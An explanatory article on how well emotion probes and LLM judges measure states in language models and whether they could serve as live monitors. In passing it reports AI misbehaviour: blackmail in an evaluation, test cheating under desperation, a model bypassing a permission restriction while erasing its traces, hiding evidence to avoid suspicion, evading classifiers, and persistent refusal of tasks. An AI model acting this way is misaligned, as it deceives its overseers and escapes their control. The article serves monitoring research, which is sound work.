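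Labellers who followed different theories of emotion would label the third conversation differently, so the theories don't settle which reading is correct. Basic-emotion theories hold that there are a few distinct emotions, each with its own mechanism. The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, for example, tied basic emotions to specific brain systems. A labeller who follows such a theory would look for the mechanism or its usual signs, find neither in the agent's log, and mark sadness as absent.

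Appraisal theories start from how an agent evaluates an event, including whether the event matters to its goals and whether it helps or hinders them. Nine failures matter to the agent's goals and hinder them, so a labeller using appraisal theory could mark sadness or frustration despite the flat tone. An LLM judge may tend toward the same labels even without instructions to use the theory. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of how well language models understand emotion, changed these evaluations of events and found that most models' emotion labels shifted roughly as appraisal theory predicts, especially for negative emotions.

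According to the theory of constructed emotion, the brain makes an emotion by using a concept to give meaning to sensations and movements, and instances of sadness need not share any mechanism. *Functionalism cannot save the classical view of emotion* (Barrett, 2017) adds that people can be emotional without awareness but not without consciousness. A labeller who applied that condition to the agent would have to leave the label blank, since no transcript shows whether a model is conscious. The same log would then have one "no", one "yes" and one blank, without any labeller having made a mistake.

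### Agreement with the right measures

Once a developer has chosen a definition, the probe should agree with other measures of the same thing and agree less with measures of different things. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, call these convergent and discriminant validation. To check both, researchers measure at least two traits by at least two methods and compare all the correlations. The invented example below measures two emotions with a probe and a judge.

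| | "Sad" probe | "Afraid" probe | Judge's sadness score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| "Afraid" probe | 0.70 | | |
| Judge's sadness score | 0.46 | 0.41 | |
| Judge's fear score | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.60 |

The "sad" probe correlates at 0.46 with the judge's sadness score but also at 0.39 with its fear score, so most of the agreement could come from general unpleasantness. The sadness and fear probes correlate with each other at 0.70, more than either does with the judge's score for its own emotion. Campbell and Fiske repeatedly found this pattern in psychology. In data on schoolchildren from 1934, classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings probably reflected how much the children liked each other more than any particular virtue.

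Nobody seems to have published a full matrix of this kind for emotion probes, but there is some evidence about how distinct they are. Hollowell took the 20 highest-scoring passages for each of 16 fear-related vectors in Gemma 2 27B. Only 72 of the 320 passages were different. "Frightened" and "scared" shared 19 of their 20 passages, which is unsurprising for near-synonyms, but so did "on edge" and "unnerved". At the high scores that would trigger an alarm, the fear vectors behaved like a single detector of text about racing hearts. A developer with 171 emotion probes therefore has far fewer than 171 separate measures.

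Ordinary sentiment is an even more obvious alternative explanation. Khan and colleagues reduced each tweet to its scores on eight emotion directions and trained a classifier on those scores to tell positive tweets from negative ones. It reached 88.7% accuracy in the smaller Qwen2.5 model and 90.7% in the larger. A classifier that used the whole activation reached 91.7% and 93.5%, so the emotion scores contain nearly all the usable sentiment information. In steering tests on tweets, a direction trained directly on sentiment had a slightly larger effect than the cleaned valence direction in both models. Khan and colleagues conclude that their results don't establish a uniquely emotional mechanism, and a developer could reasonably ask what the emotion labels add beyond sentiment.

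Discriminant evidence can never be complete. A researcher can show that a "desperate" probe differs from probes for urgency, sentiment and determination, but an untested concept may still explain its readings.

### Control tasks for the probe itself

A probe can also succeed by memorising the answers during training. To measure how much probes can memorise, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained them on a real task and a meaningless control task. In the real task, probes used the activations of ELMo, an early language model, to assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech labels. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang gave each word in the vocabulary one of the same labels at random, and the word kept that label wherever it appeared. A probe can do well on the control task only by memorising each word's label. Hewitt and Liang call the difference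 between the two accuracies selectivity.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The network gains a tenth of a point on the real task and far more on the meaningless one. This is a reason for caution about Zhang and Zhong's emotion classifiers, which were similar small networks. The choice of layer also matters. ELMo's first layer gave the linear probe slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). Choosing a layer by accuracy alone can therefore favour the one where word identity is easiest to read.

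A researcher could test emotion probes by randomly assigning an emotion to each of the 100 story topics, so that every story about a job interview counts as "sad" and every story about a wedding as "angry", whatever the characters feel. If a probe trained on these labels does well on new stories about the same topics, it can learn topics, so its accuracy on the real labels may partly reflect topic rather than emotion.

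Selectivity is only a rough guide, however. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a task with random labels is unlike anything in natural language and is best solved by pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when the probes read a randomly initialised model, so the score depends on the representations as well as the probe. Control tasks also don't show whether a probe has learned the emotion or something that accompanies it in the training stories, so a probe that had learned general unpleasantness could still score very well.

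### Correcting a correlation for noise

Random error lowers the correlation between two measures, and Campbell and Fiske advise judging any correlation in the light of both measures' reliabilities. Suppose each score is the sum of a stable part and an independent random error. Its reliability is the stable part's share of the variance. The errors add to the spread of both scores but not to their covariance, so

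correlation of stable parts = observed correlation / √(reliability 1 × reliability 2)

The correlation between probe and judge for valence in Mythos Preview is 0.46. If the probe's reliability were 0.8 and the judge's 0.6, the correlation corrected for measurement error would be 0.46/√0.48, or about 0.66, and the shared variance would rise from 21% to 44%.

The corrected correlation depends on what the researcher counts as error. A probe run twice on the same text should give almost the same reading, so its reliability across repeated runs is close to 1. If the same judge rates the same transcripts twice with a reliability of 0.9, the corrected correlation is only 0.48. To get 0.66, the researcher has to measure reliability more broadly, such as across probes built from different stories and judges built on different models. But two judges may disagree because they define sadness differently,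 and the formula then treats that difference as noise.

The correction also leaves in everything stable that the measures share, including sensitivity to emotional wording. It does not improve the alarm either, because the 0.66 is an estimate of how well noise-free measures would agree, and the developer's threshold applies to the noisy score.

Construct validity usually can't be expressed as a single number, but Cronbach and Meehl show how to set rough bounds on it. If creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with an arithmetic test, at least 16% of the reliable variance in the creativity test comes from something other than creativity. A correlation of 0.60 with a relevant laboratory task suggests that at least 36% reflects creativity, so the share lies between 36% and 84%. A developer could set similar bounds for a "desperate" probe,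 using a test set where emotional vocabulary and functional desperation vary independently. They could replace the arithmetic test with a crude vocabulary score, and the laboratory task with the fall in cheating when researchers remove the "desperate" component from each session. The range might be just as wide, but it would be more informative than a single correlation with a judge.

### When the judge makes the mistakes

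Even with an agreed definition, mistakes in the labels can make a probe look worse or better than it is. Suppose 100 of 10,000 conversations have the target state and a perfect probe flags exactly those 100. The judge that supplies the labels misses 20 of them and makes no other mistakes.

| | Judge: present | Judge: absent | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Probe flags | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Probe does not flag | 0 | 9,900 | 9,900 |
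| Total | 80 | 9,920 | 10,000 |

The probe appears to have 20 false positives among 9,920 negatives, a rate of 0.2%. If the developer allows at most 0.1%, the perfect probe fails. It would pass only if the judge missed no more than nine of the 100 cases. In general, if the state occurs in a share p of conversations and the judge misses a share m of those, a perfect probe has an apparent false-positive rate of

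pm / (1 − p + pm)

Here p is 0.01 and m is 0.2. No improvement to the probe can remove these apparent errors, because they come from the labels.

A probe that missed the same 20 cases as the judge would appear to catch everything with no false positives, so it would score better than a probe that found those cases. A developer who chose by score would pick the worse probe. The 20 missed cases may also be the ones that matter most, since a judge is likely to overlook a state that leaves no trace in the tone.

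The judge's false alarms distort the true-positive rate instead. If the judge also marks the state as present in 50 of the other 9,900 conversations, there are 130 positive labels. The perfect probe flags only 80 of these, so its measured true-positive rate is 62%.

Asking people to reread the transcripts where the probe and judge disagree would correct simple mistakes. It wouldn't help much if the state left no sign in the transcript, and it would miss any mistake that the probe and judge share. So the developer should also check a random sample of the cases where the two agree, ideally with interventions like those used to test for functional emotions.

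A probe could eventually become more trustworthy than the judge first used to validate it. Cronbach and Meehl describe how this happened with thermometers. People first accepted them because the readings roughly matched what felt hot or cold, then found that they gave more regular results than touch did. For instance, the melting point of a substance varied little from sample to sample. Similarly, a "desperate" probe would need to outperform the judge's ratings at predicting when agents edit their tests, in several kinds of task. Without such a result, a developer has little basis for siding with the probe when it disagrees with the judge.

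### The objection that the vectors are not emotional

Peiris suggests that emotion vectors are proxies for situations, which raises a deeper problem than bad labels. A search for directions that match 171 human emotion words will find whatever in the model correlates with those words. The model's activations may instead be organised around how tight the constraints are, whether anyone is watching, how many actions remain and whether the consequences are reversible. The emotion vectors would then capture only part of this structure.

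Some of the gap is geometric. The 171 vectors add up to zero because each is a difference from their common mean, so they span at most 170 dimensions, while an activation in Gemma 2 27B has 4,608. Any change at right angles to all the emotion vectors leaves every reading unchanged. This is true of any small set of probes, and activations vary much more in some directions than others, so the dimension count alone doesn't show how much the emotion probes miss.

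Some independent evidence suggests that a model can represent one emotion with several features. *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to look for features that respond to emotional text. A passage about grief activated separate features for loss, absence, loneliness, memory, love and physical heaviness, rather than a single grief feature. A "sad" vector may well be an average of such features, with weights that depend on the training stories.

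Peiris also points to an episode in which Mythos Preview tried to prove something unprovable. The "desperate" reading rose during the honest attempts, fell when the model settled on a trivial trick, and jumped briefly when it doubted the trick would work. "Hopeful" and "satisfied" then rose as it presented an incorrect proof. Peiris finds this satisfaction odd if the vectors represent emotions but natural if they follow the situation, since the model had found a way to finish. This is weak evidence, because people are often satisfied with wrong proofs. The episode counts against the emotion interpretation only if the model knew its proof was wrong.

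The most direct test would be Peiris's proposal to take emotion readings during the same model's episodes of concealment. Anthropic reported that concealment features were active in these episodes but did not report emotion readings. In one episode, the model got around a permission restriction with code that erased its own traces. In another, it widened a confidence interval to avoid looking suspicious. If the emotion readings were flat in these episodes, the structure that matters for safety would lie outside the emotion vectors.

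In the permission episode, a tool that translates activations into words described rising excitement while the model built the workaround, but only strategy while it hid what it had done. On Peiris's account, functional emotions should persist through both phases, whereas readings that only reflect the situation should flatten during the cover-up.

Two further tests compare the emotion vectors with other features, first by direction and then by timing. Anthropic found that a feature for unsafe and risky code had a cosine similarity of about 0.13 with its ten nearest emotion vectors. Two random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions would typically have a similarity within 0.02 of zero, so the overlap is probably real. But each of those vectors accounts for less than 2% of the feature's squared length. Peiris wants the same measurements for the concealment features. Peiris also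 asks whether features for cheating become active before the "desperate" reading rises. If they do, or if both rise together, Peiris would treat desperation as a by-product of the situation.

These tests would be useful, but they can't do everything Peiris wants. Flat readings during concealment would show that the monitor can miss concealment, but they wouldn't show that "desperate" is the wrong name for what happens when an agent runs out of options, because a person can also cover their tracks calmly. The timing test has a similar weakness. Appraisal theories hold that emotions arise from evaluating a situation, so an earlier signal about the situation is compatible with both explanations.

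### Whether a functional definition is enough

One reply is that emotions themselves carry information about situations. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a framework for assessing AI consciousness, describes emotions as compressed signals that summarise an organism's assessment of its situation and adjust its behaviour to match. If that is right, finding information about the situation in an emotion vector doesn't count against reading the vector as an emotion.

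*Investigating Emotions as Functional States Distinct From Feelings* (Adolphs and Andler, 2018) provides the philosophical basis for this reply. Adolphs and Andler argue that alien scientists with no concept of conscious experience would have to assume internal states they could not observe directly in order to explain complex behaviour on Earth, and that one class of these states would roughly match emotions. On this view, a state is an emotion because of its causes and effects, including its links to other internal states. A state that arises when goals are blocked, predicts shortcuts and helps to cause them could therefore qualify as functional desperation, even if its vector also encodes the number of options left.

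Predicting behavior isn't enough to make a reading correct. A count of failed tests might predict cheating very well, but nobody would call it an emotion. A developer also can't tell from the activations alone what caused them. Adolphs and Andler borrow an example from the philosopher Donald Davidson, in which a chemical burn leaves skin in exactly the same condition as sunburn but isn't sunburn because the sun didn't cause it. Likewise, two identical "desperate" readings could differ in whether they indicate a functional emotion.

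Barrett objects to functional definitions because researchers stipulate them and can adjust them to fit any result. Anger alone can serve to overcome an obstacle, win a competition, ward off a threat or appear powerful. The same objection applies to emotion vectors. The desperation vector made Sonnet 4.5 cheat more, while the frustration vector made Mythos Preview less destructive, and researchers could easily invent a function afterwards to explain each finding. A functional definition can be tested only if researchers say beforehand which behaviours a high reading should precede, in which settings, and what result would count against the definition.

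With that condition, the reply seems right about the name. If the "desperate" vector has the causes and effects that people expect of desperation, there is little reason to insist that it represents something else. But Peiris is right about the risk for a monitor. If the vector actually tracks having few options left, it will detect desperation reliably only while the two occur together, and deployment traffic is varied enough to include cases where they don't.

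A developer can vary the user's pleading and the agent's lack of options independently. In half of a set of coding sessions, the user pleads that their job depends on the result, and in the other half they write neutrally. Within each half, the agent is allowed to report that the task is impossible in half of the sessions. If the "desperate" reading rises with both pleading and lack of options, but cheating rises only with lack of options, a probe for remaining options would be a better alarm for cheating. The "desperate" probe would raise false alarms when users are anxious. If cheating rose with the "desperate" reading even among sessions with the same options, the reading would help predict cheating beyond what the options predict.

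Cronbach and Meehl write, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." A "desperate" probe could pass this experiment and support the inference that an agent with a high reading is more likely to cheat. The claims that a high reading means the model is distressed and that a low reading means it is concealing nothing would each need separate evidence.

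## What probes and judges show on training, evaluation and deployment transcripts

An experiment that varies the user's pleading separately from the agent's options uses sessions written for the purpose. Researchers have also run emotion probes on transcripts collected for other reasons, mostly from evaluations and training. Nearly all the published figures for conversations with real users come from LLM judges rather than probes.

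### Evaluation transcripts

Sofroniew and colleagues ran their probes on transcripts of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from more than 6,000 evaluation scenarios. For each probe, they ranked the transcripts by its mean reading on the Assistant's tokens and looked through the top 50. They described a few of the more interesting cases, which came from audits run by another model.

In one case, a user asks about a clause in an attached contract, but the attachment is missing. The "surprised" reading is low on the user's message and jumps in the model's reasoning when it notices this. In another, a user wants to make a mobile game more engaging for young, low-income players who already spend heavily on its chance-based features. The "angry" reading is high while the model lists the possible harms and somewhat lower in the refusal. In what the researchers describe as an internal session of Claude Code, Anthropic's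 coding agent, the "desperate" reading rises when the model notes that it has used 501,000 tokens and still has work to do. The model's wording there is businesslike, so the reading doesn't just reflect its tone.

The longest example tracks the "desperate" reading through the list-summing task from the steering experiments. The reading is low during the first attempt and rises as the tests keep failing. It is high when the model considers a formula that would pass the tests without solving the problem, falls when the tests pass, and partly rises again while the model reruns them to be sure. The fall is evidence that the probe doesn't respond only to long sessions or to talk of tests, since the reading would then have stayed high.

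The blackmail transcript is harder to interpret. The "desperate" reading jumps at an email in which Kyle begs a colleague to keep the affair secret, before the model has written anything. It is high again when the model plans the blackmail. By then the model has its own deadline, seven minutes away, but it is also writing about a desperate man, so the reading could reflect the model's situation, Kyle's, or both.

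### How the choice of examples affects the evidence

These 50 transcripts are about 0.8% of the 6,000, so they show what the probes respond to at a very strict threshold. Ranking by the mean also favours transcripts with a steady emotional tone over those with a few intense replies.

Having many probes makes it easier to find one that seems to match a transcript. If the researchers made a list for all 171 emotions, the lists had 8,550 places for roughly 6,000 transcripts, so the average transcript appeared on more than one. Someone who picks the best-fitting emotion after seeing a dramatic moment will nearly always find a high reading. If 20 independent probes produced only noise, the highest reading would still average about 1.9 standard deviations above its probe's mean. A stricter test would name the emotion and the moment in advance, for instance by predicting that "surprised" will rise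 whenever an attachment is missing, and then check every such transcript.

The colours in the published examples are scaled separately for each transcript. They run from −1 to 1, where 1 is the 99th percentile of the absolute values of that transcript's readings. The same reading can therefore look bright red in a calm transcript and faint in a tense one.

A probe that depends only on vocabulary could also produce a convincing example. *World Properties without World Models* discusses Sofroniew and colleagues' example text for "desperate", about a man who faces arrest, has lost his job and has been left by his wife. The text never uses the word "desperate", but it contains many words that often occur near it, so a probe built from fixed word vectors could pick out the same text. The rise and fall during the list task is better evidence, though a single transcript can't show how often a probe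 behaves this way.

### Training transcripts

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Sofroniew and colleagues ran some of their probes on transcripts of these attempts and grouped those with the highest readings. Most of the high readings came from role-play or emotional text in the prompt, so the precision of the top readings for the Assistant's own reactions was probably below 50%. A stricter threshold might not improve precision, because a character in a melodramatic scene can express an emotion more strongly than an agent whose browser has stopped responding.

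The remaining cases mostly involve tasks going wrong. The "frustrated" probe responded when an application didn't number a list as instructed, and the "panicked" probe responded when the model had to give a user new permissions but found no such user. The "unsettled", "paranoid" and "hysterical" probes responded when the model checked the same answer over and over. In one transcript, which a judge could have found without a probe, the model announced an "absolutely final" answer in capital letters and then decided to look again.

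For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic made internal readings part of its routine checks on training. The readings came from sparse autoencoder features, including some for distress, instead of emotion vectors. The researchers regularly sampled transcripts, recorded each feature's maximum activation in each one, and flagged transcripts where any maximum was in the 99th percentile of a calibration set. An automated Claude pipeline grouped the flagged transcripts and removed groups in which the model was only reading about the feature's concept or writing fiction. After further filtering, people read the most concerning groups.

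Because the threshold is a percentile, each feature will flag about 1% of transcripts similar to the calibration set, even if none of them involves distress. With 20 independent features, about 18% of transcripts would get at least one flag. The results therefore depend heavily on filtering out false flags, but Anthropic doesn't report how many flags it removed or how many of the remaining ones were correct.

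The system can still find episodes worth reading. In one, a bug had left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead. A feature for guilt and shame over wrongdoing was active while it planned this. The workaround was valid, so someone who checked only the result might have seen no problem, but Anthropic worried that rewarding it could teach the model to ignore restrictions. In checks on the later Claude Opus 4.8, distress features led Anthropic to transcripts in which the model kept switching between answers. The company sometimes fixed training problems found this way, but never used the feature readings as a direct training signal.

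### Repeated failure and answer thrashing

Anthropic also applied emotion vectors to long transcripts in which Mythos Preview repeatedly failed at a task. In one, the tool for running commands returned no output, and the model made 847 attempts to get around this, including writing the output into filenames and sending it through internet address lookups. The "frustrated" reading peaked early, "desperate" built up gradually and then fluctuated, and "sorry" rose near the end as the model drafted and redrafted an apology.

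General unpleasantness alone would not explain why the three readings peak at different times. But much of the pattern can be explained by what the model was writing, since it wrote a code comment saying that things were getting desperate and was writing an apology when the "sorry" reading rose. Anthropic says that negative emotion is frequently visible in both the text and the readings in such cases. It also reports that high readings sometimes came before undesirable behaviour such as cheating, but does not say how often they came before an honest admission of failure.

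In answer thrashing, a rarer kind of failure, the model intends to write one word or number, writes another, notices the mistake and then repeats it, often with growing signs of anger or distress. Anthropic estimates that this happened in about 0.01% of Mythos Preview's training transcripts. Averaged over 40 examples, the readings for "stubborn", "obstinate" and "outraged" jumped at the first wrong answer, stayed high during the thrashing and returned to normal when the model recovered. The readings for "safe", "content" and "calm" moved in the opposite direction.

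This is better evidence than a list of top readings because the researchers selected the 40 cases by what the model did, so the results show the average probe readings when a known problem occurs. The average could hide a lot of variation, since ten very high readings and 30 ordinary ones can give the same mean as 40 moderately high ones. The model also complains in the text, so emotional wording may account for part of the rise. A useful comparison would be episodes in which the model makes and corrects the same mistake without complaining. If "outraged" jumped there too, the probe would be responding to the mistake as well as the complaints.

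### Judges on deployment traffic

Anthropic used LLM judges to rate Mythos Preview's apparent affect in real use, on a scale from strongly negative to strongly positive. Apparent affect covers both expressions and behaviour that people would associate with an emotion. The judges rated coding sessions inside Anthropic and use by outside partners. For the partners, Anthropic used Clio, a tool that gives staff summary statistics about conversations while protecting users' privacy.

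The table shows the main results from the April card and from the May card for Opus 4.8. The first row covers earlier models on Anthropic's chat service, Claude.ai, and its three shares add up to only 94.7%.

| Model and setting | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Earlier models, Claude.ai | 40.6% | 52.4% | 1.7% |
| Mythos Preview, internal and partner use | not given | not given | 1–2% |
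| Opus 4.8, Claude.ai | 57.7% | 39.7% | 2.6% |
| Opus 4.8, Claude Code | 23.9% | 73.5% | 2.3% |

The April card's overview reports mild negative affect in 4% of cases in both training and deployment, but the detailed results give 3.6% for training and 1–2% for deployment. The detailed figures are probably more reliable.

These results have something that the probe results lack, which is a denominator. Anthropic rated 40,000 conversations per model on each of Claude.ai and Claude Code for the May card. With a random sample of that size, chance would move the 2.6% by only about 0.16 percentage points either way. Mistakes by the judge could move it much further. The share that a judge marks as negative is

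measured share = p × true-positive rate + (1 − p) × false-positive rate

where p is the real share. If the judge catches 80% of negative conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the others, a measured 2.6% means that the real share is about 2.0%. If it wrongly flags 2.6% of the others, there may be no negative conversations at all. If it makes no false alarms but catches only half of the negative conversations, the real share is 5.2%. Neither card gives the judge's error rates, so the figures are more useful for comparing models rated by the same judge than as estimates of how often negative affect occurs.

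Even comparisons between models can mislead. In Claude Code, 2.3% of Opus 4.8 sessions were rated negative, compared with 1.9% for Opus 4.7. With 40,000 sessions per model, that gap is too large to be chance if the sessions are independent, but a model that writes more openly about its difficulties would also get more negative ratings.

Almost all the negative affect came from task failure. In the April data from Claude.ai, 97% of negative conversations combined a failed task with criticism from the user, and in the May data task failure accounted for 92.3%. This helps a developer decide where to look, but a negative rating may add little to a record of failed tasks. To test whether a probe adds anything, the developer could compare its readings across sessions where the failures were equally serious and the users equally harsh, since a user's anger can affect the reading on the reply.

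The results also depend on the categories the judges use. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic sampled 2,000 training transcripts at regular intervals and had a judge choose one of seven emotional tones for each. The judge labelled 22% as frustrated and 58% as engaged. The 22% can't be compared with the 3.6% for Mythos Preview, because a transcript can be mostly frustrated in tone without counting as negative on another scale.

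Frustration and long bouts of uncertainty became less common towards the end of Opus 4.8's training. Anthropic believes this was a real reduction, since nothing in training penalised the model for expressing them. Probe readings from the same checkpoints would be a good test of this. If the text became calmer while the readings stayed high, the model might have learned to express these states less without any change in the underlying representation.

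### Cases that the judges missed

Several Anthropic employees reported that Mythos Preview had given up on a task, saying it was too difficult and it did not want to continue. It kept refusing even after several more messages. The affect judges did not detect these sessions, but employees reported them often enough that Anthropic suspected they were not isolated incidents.

The judges should have caught these cases under Anthropic's definition of apparent affect, which includes behaviour, because people would usually take giving up and refusing to continue as a sign of discouragement. A judge of tone alone could reasonably call a polite refusal neutral, since its wording may contain no negative emotion. Nobody knows how many similar sessions went unreported, so these cases can't be used to calculate a true-positive rate.

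These refusals would make a good test for emotion probes, because the employees noticed them without a judge or a probe. Anthropic could read "resigned" and "desperate" just before each refusal and compare the results with earlier replies in the same session. It would also need readings from sessions in which the model stopped for a good reason, such as a missing password. If the readings were higher only before the refusals, a probe would be detecting something the judges miss. Anthropic has not reported such readings.

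### Probe readings from real users

A search on 6 December 2026 found no published emotion-probe readings on a representative sample of a deployed model's traffic, and no readings on real traffic published with both a threshold and an error rate. The search did not cover every recent system card or every laboratory, so such work may exist.

In May, Anthropic ran its emotion probes on questions about Opus 4.8's circumstances, but used judges for deployment transcripts. Neither the Claude Sonnet 5 card nor the Opus 5 card has a section on emotion probes. Anthropic describes affect in training and deployment as roughly neutral in the Sonnet 5 card and as neutral to mildly positive in the Opus 5 card.

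The closest case is Anthropic's study of destructive actions by Mythos Preview in real coding sessions inside the company. The researchers selected sessions with a destructive action, so the readings can show what precedes a known problem, but not how often similar readings occur when nothing goes wrong.

Outside Anthropic, Dejan AI's company blog post *Do All Large Language Models Have Emotions?* describes running emotion vectors on 5,000 samples of real chats from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 5,000 samples from The Pile, a large text collection. The post presents the most active emotions as evidence that the vectors work on real text, but a list of active emotions doesn't show how often a reading is wrong. Other models wrote the chat replies, so the test concerns only emotion concepts in text.

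*Reading Between The Lines* (2026) is further from real use. It built 23 emotion vectors in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 2,875 stories and used them to analyse invented legal testimony that a different model wrote, so the same limit applies.

### Why a random sample is needed

Reviewers have to check unflagged conversations to estimate how many cases a probe misses. Suppose a probe flags 500 of 100,000 conversations. Reviewers check 100 of the flagged conversations and find the target state in 40, so about 200 of the 500 flags are correct. They also check 1,000 randomly chosen unflagged conversations and find the state in three. That suggests about 300 missed cases among the 99,500 unflagged conversations, so the probe catches roughly 200 of the estimated 500 cases, or 40%.

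Without the second sample, the reviewers would know the precision but could not estimate the true-positive rate. Even with it, the estimate is rough, because three cases in 1,000 is compatible with about 60 to 870 missed cases overall. The true-positive rate could therefore be anywhere from about 19% to 77%.

A simple random sample is not enough for rarer targets. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. A random sample of 1,000 completions would contain fewer than 0.1 such cases on average. Reviewers can check more sessions from groups where the state is more likely, such as failed tasks or intermediate probe readings, and give each of those sessions less weight to correct for the oversampling. They still need some sessions from every group, including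 groups where they expect to find nothing.

### Models can tell evaluations from real use

Evaluation transcripts are easy to share and label, but a probe validated on them may not work on deployment traffic, because the model may process the two differently. Anthropic says in the Sonnet 5 card that the model's internal representations appear to largely distinguish evaluations from real use.

Anthropic's researchers built probes for evaluation awareness in Opus 4.8 and ran them on employees' coding sessions and on audits that simulated such sessions. Even when the audits were based on real sessions, only about 30% of them had readings at or below the median real session. The figure would be about 50% if both kinds of transcript had the same distribution of readings. Assuming normal distributions with equal spread, 30% corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.64, so the overlap is large. Audits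 in other settings were easier to tell apart from real sessions.

These probes measure evaluation awareness, not emotion, so they don't show that emotion readings shift by a similar amount. Some shift would be unsurprising, though, because if a model represents a shutdown threat as part of a test, its activations may be closer to those it has when writing fiction. Mythos 5's readings, for instance, changed when the questions came with an introduction from the welfare team. Anthropic says evaluation awareness has had only modest effects on Sonnet 5's behaviour, but a small shift could still matter when a reading is near a threshold.

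Evaluations also contain more dramatic situations than ordinary use, because researchers write many of them to provoke bad behaviour. Sofroniew and colleagues standardised their blackmail readings using the mean and standard deviation of the 6,000 evaluation transcripts. A "desperate" reading two standard deviations above that mean might be much rarer in ordinary coding sessions, or it might be common there for an unrelated reason, such as a particular error log format.

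### Anthropic's proposal for live monitoring

Sofroniew and colleagues suggest running emotion probes on deployed models in real time. If the representation of an emotion such as desperation or anger became strongly active, the system could check the model's output more carefully, send the case to a person or try to calm the model's internal state. They do not report testing this.

These responses need different levels of accuracy. An extra automated check takes fairly few resources, so a developer could accept many false alarms. Human review takes more resources and exposes a user's conversation to another person. Changing the model's state carries the most risk, because steering Sonnet 4.5 toward calm made it more sycophantic, and similar steering made Mythos Preview more likely to act destructively.

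Anthropic's training checks removed fiction and reading passages after grouping many flagged transcripts. A live monitor would have to filter out such text, including role-play, during the conversation, perhaps by having a judge review only the replies the probe flags. The judge could discard a grieving character in a novel, but it might also discard a calm-sounding reply that the model wrote under a functional emotion.

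### Privacy

A probe can score conversations without anyone reading them, but someone has to read some of them to check the scores. Clio's protections limit this by hiding groups of conversations below a minimum size. In the Opus 4.8 data, strong negative affect was rare enough to fall below that size on both Claude.ai and Claude Code. If it occurred in 0.01% of conversations, a sample of 40,000 would contain about four. Summary statistics are therefore least useful for extreme states, which are what the proposed monitor would look for.

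Deleting the text and keeping the activations would not fully protect privacy, because stored activations may still reveal what a conversation was about. Anthropic's tool for translating activations into words demonstrates this risk, though its output can include false details. It is safer to get labelled sessions from employees and from users who agree to have their conversations read. But employees do a lot of coding, and people in a personal crisis may be less willing to volunteer, so error rates measured on these groups may not hold for everyone else.

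## What deployed probes for other concepts have achieved

Probes for some other concepts already run on live traffic. Google uses them in user-facing versions of Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of the system that monitors the company's internal traffic. Developers of these probes have already worked on some problems that an emotion probe would also face, such as long inputs and rare targets.

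### How Google DeepMind tested its probes

The study by Kramár and colleagues informed the design of the probes in Gemini. Kramár and colleagues trained probes to read Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations on a user's input and tell whether it asks for help with an attack. These probes don't score the model's reply. Their published error rates come from test sets, not live traffic.

Requests for help with an attack look a lot like requests from people defending their own systems, and somewhat like ordinary coding requests. The researchers therefore collected benign examples of both everyday requests, including real user traffic with personal details removed, and "hard negatives", which are harmless security questions such as how the 2017 Equifax breach worked. They used the validation data to set the threshold.

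| Data | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short everyday requests | yes | yes | yes |
| Short attacks | yes | yes | yes |
| Short hard negatives | yes | no | yes |
| Multi-turn attacks and hard negatives | yes | no | yes |
| Long everyday requests and long attacks | no | no | yes |

Even the short everyday requests differed between stages, with the training traffic coming from one Google product and the validation and test traffic from another. The test set consisted entirely of coding requests, which the validation set did not include. This is a much harder test than holding out a tenth of the training data, the method that gave the probe for lasting emotions its misleadingly high accuracy.

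A developer could test an emotion probe in the same way, using hard negatives such as an error log full of the word "fatal", a translated letter from a desperate man, and a passage about a grieving character in a novel. The letter and the novel are negatives only if the probe is meant to detect the Assistant's own functional emotion.

### Combining token scores over long prompts

The simplest probe in the study averages a linear score over all tokens. It missed 13.7% of short attacks but 99.1% of attacks inside long prompts.

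An attention probe might be expected to do better, because it learns which tokens to weight most. It first passes each activation h(j) through a small neural network, which gives a vector y(j). It then computes

score = [a(1) v·y(1) + … + a(n) v·y(n)] / [a(1) + … + a(n)], where a(j) = exp(q·y(j))

Here q and v are learned vectors, and the full probe adds up several such scores, called heads, each with its own q and v. This probe still missed 87.9% of the long attacks. If 20 attack tokens each get a weight of e^5, or about 148, and every other token gets a weight of 1, the attack has 75% of the total weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens but only 0.3% in a prompt of 900,000 tokens.

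Kramár and colleagues' MultiMax design removes the dilution by taking only the highest-scoring token for each of H heads:

score = max over j of v(1)·y(j) + … + max over j of v(H)·y(j)

Their other main design keeps the attention formula but applies it to ten tokens at a time. For the window that ends at token t,

r(t) = [a(t−9) v·y(t−9) + … + a(t) v·y(t)] / [a(t−9) + … + a(t)]

and the score is the highest r(t) in the prompt. The length of the rest of the prompt no longer affects how much a harmful passage counts.

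They also tested an older method from *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, Anthropic, 2025). At each token, this method averages the linear score with the running value so far, then keeps the highest result. One token with a score of 5 among zeros therefore produces a maximum of 2.5, compared with 0.5 in a ten-token window with equal weights.

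In the table, the "flagged" columns give false-positive rates, and the "missed" columns give the share of attacks that a classifier fails to flag. The weighted error combines the rates from all the test sets and gives the most weight to false alarms on everyday requests.

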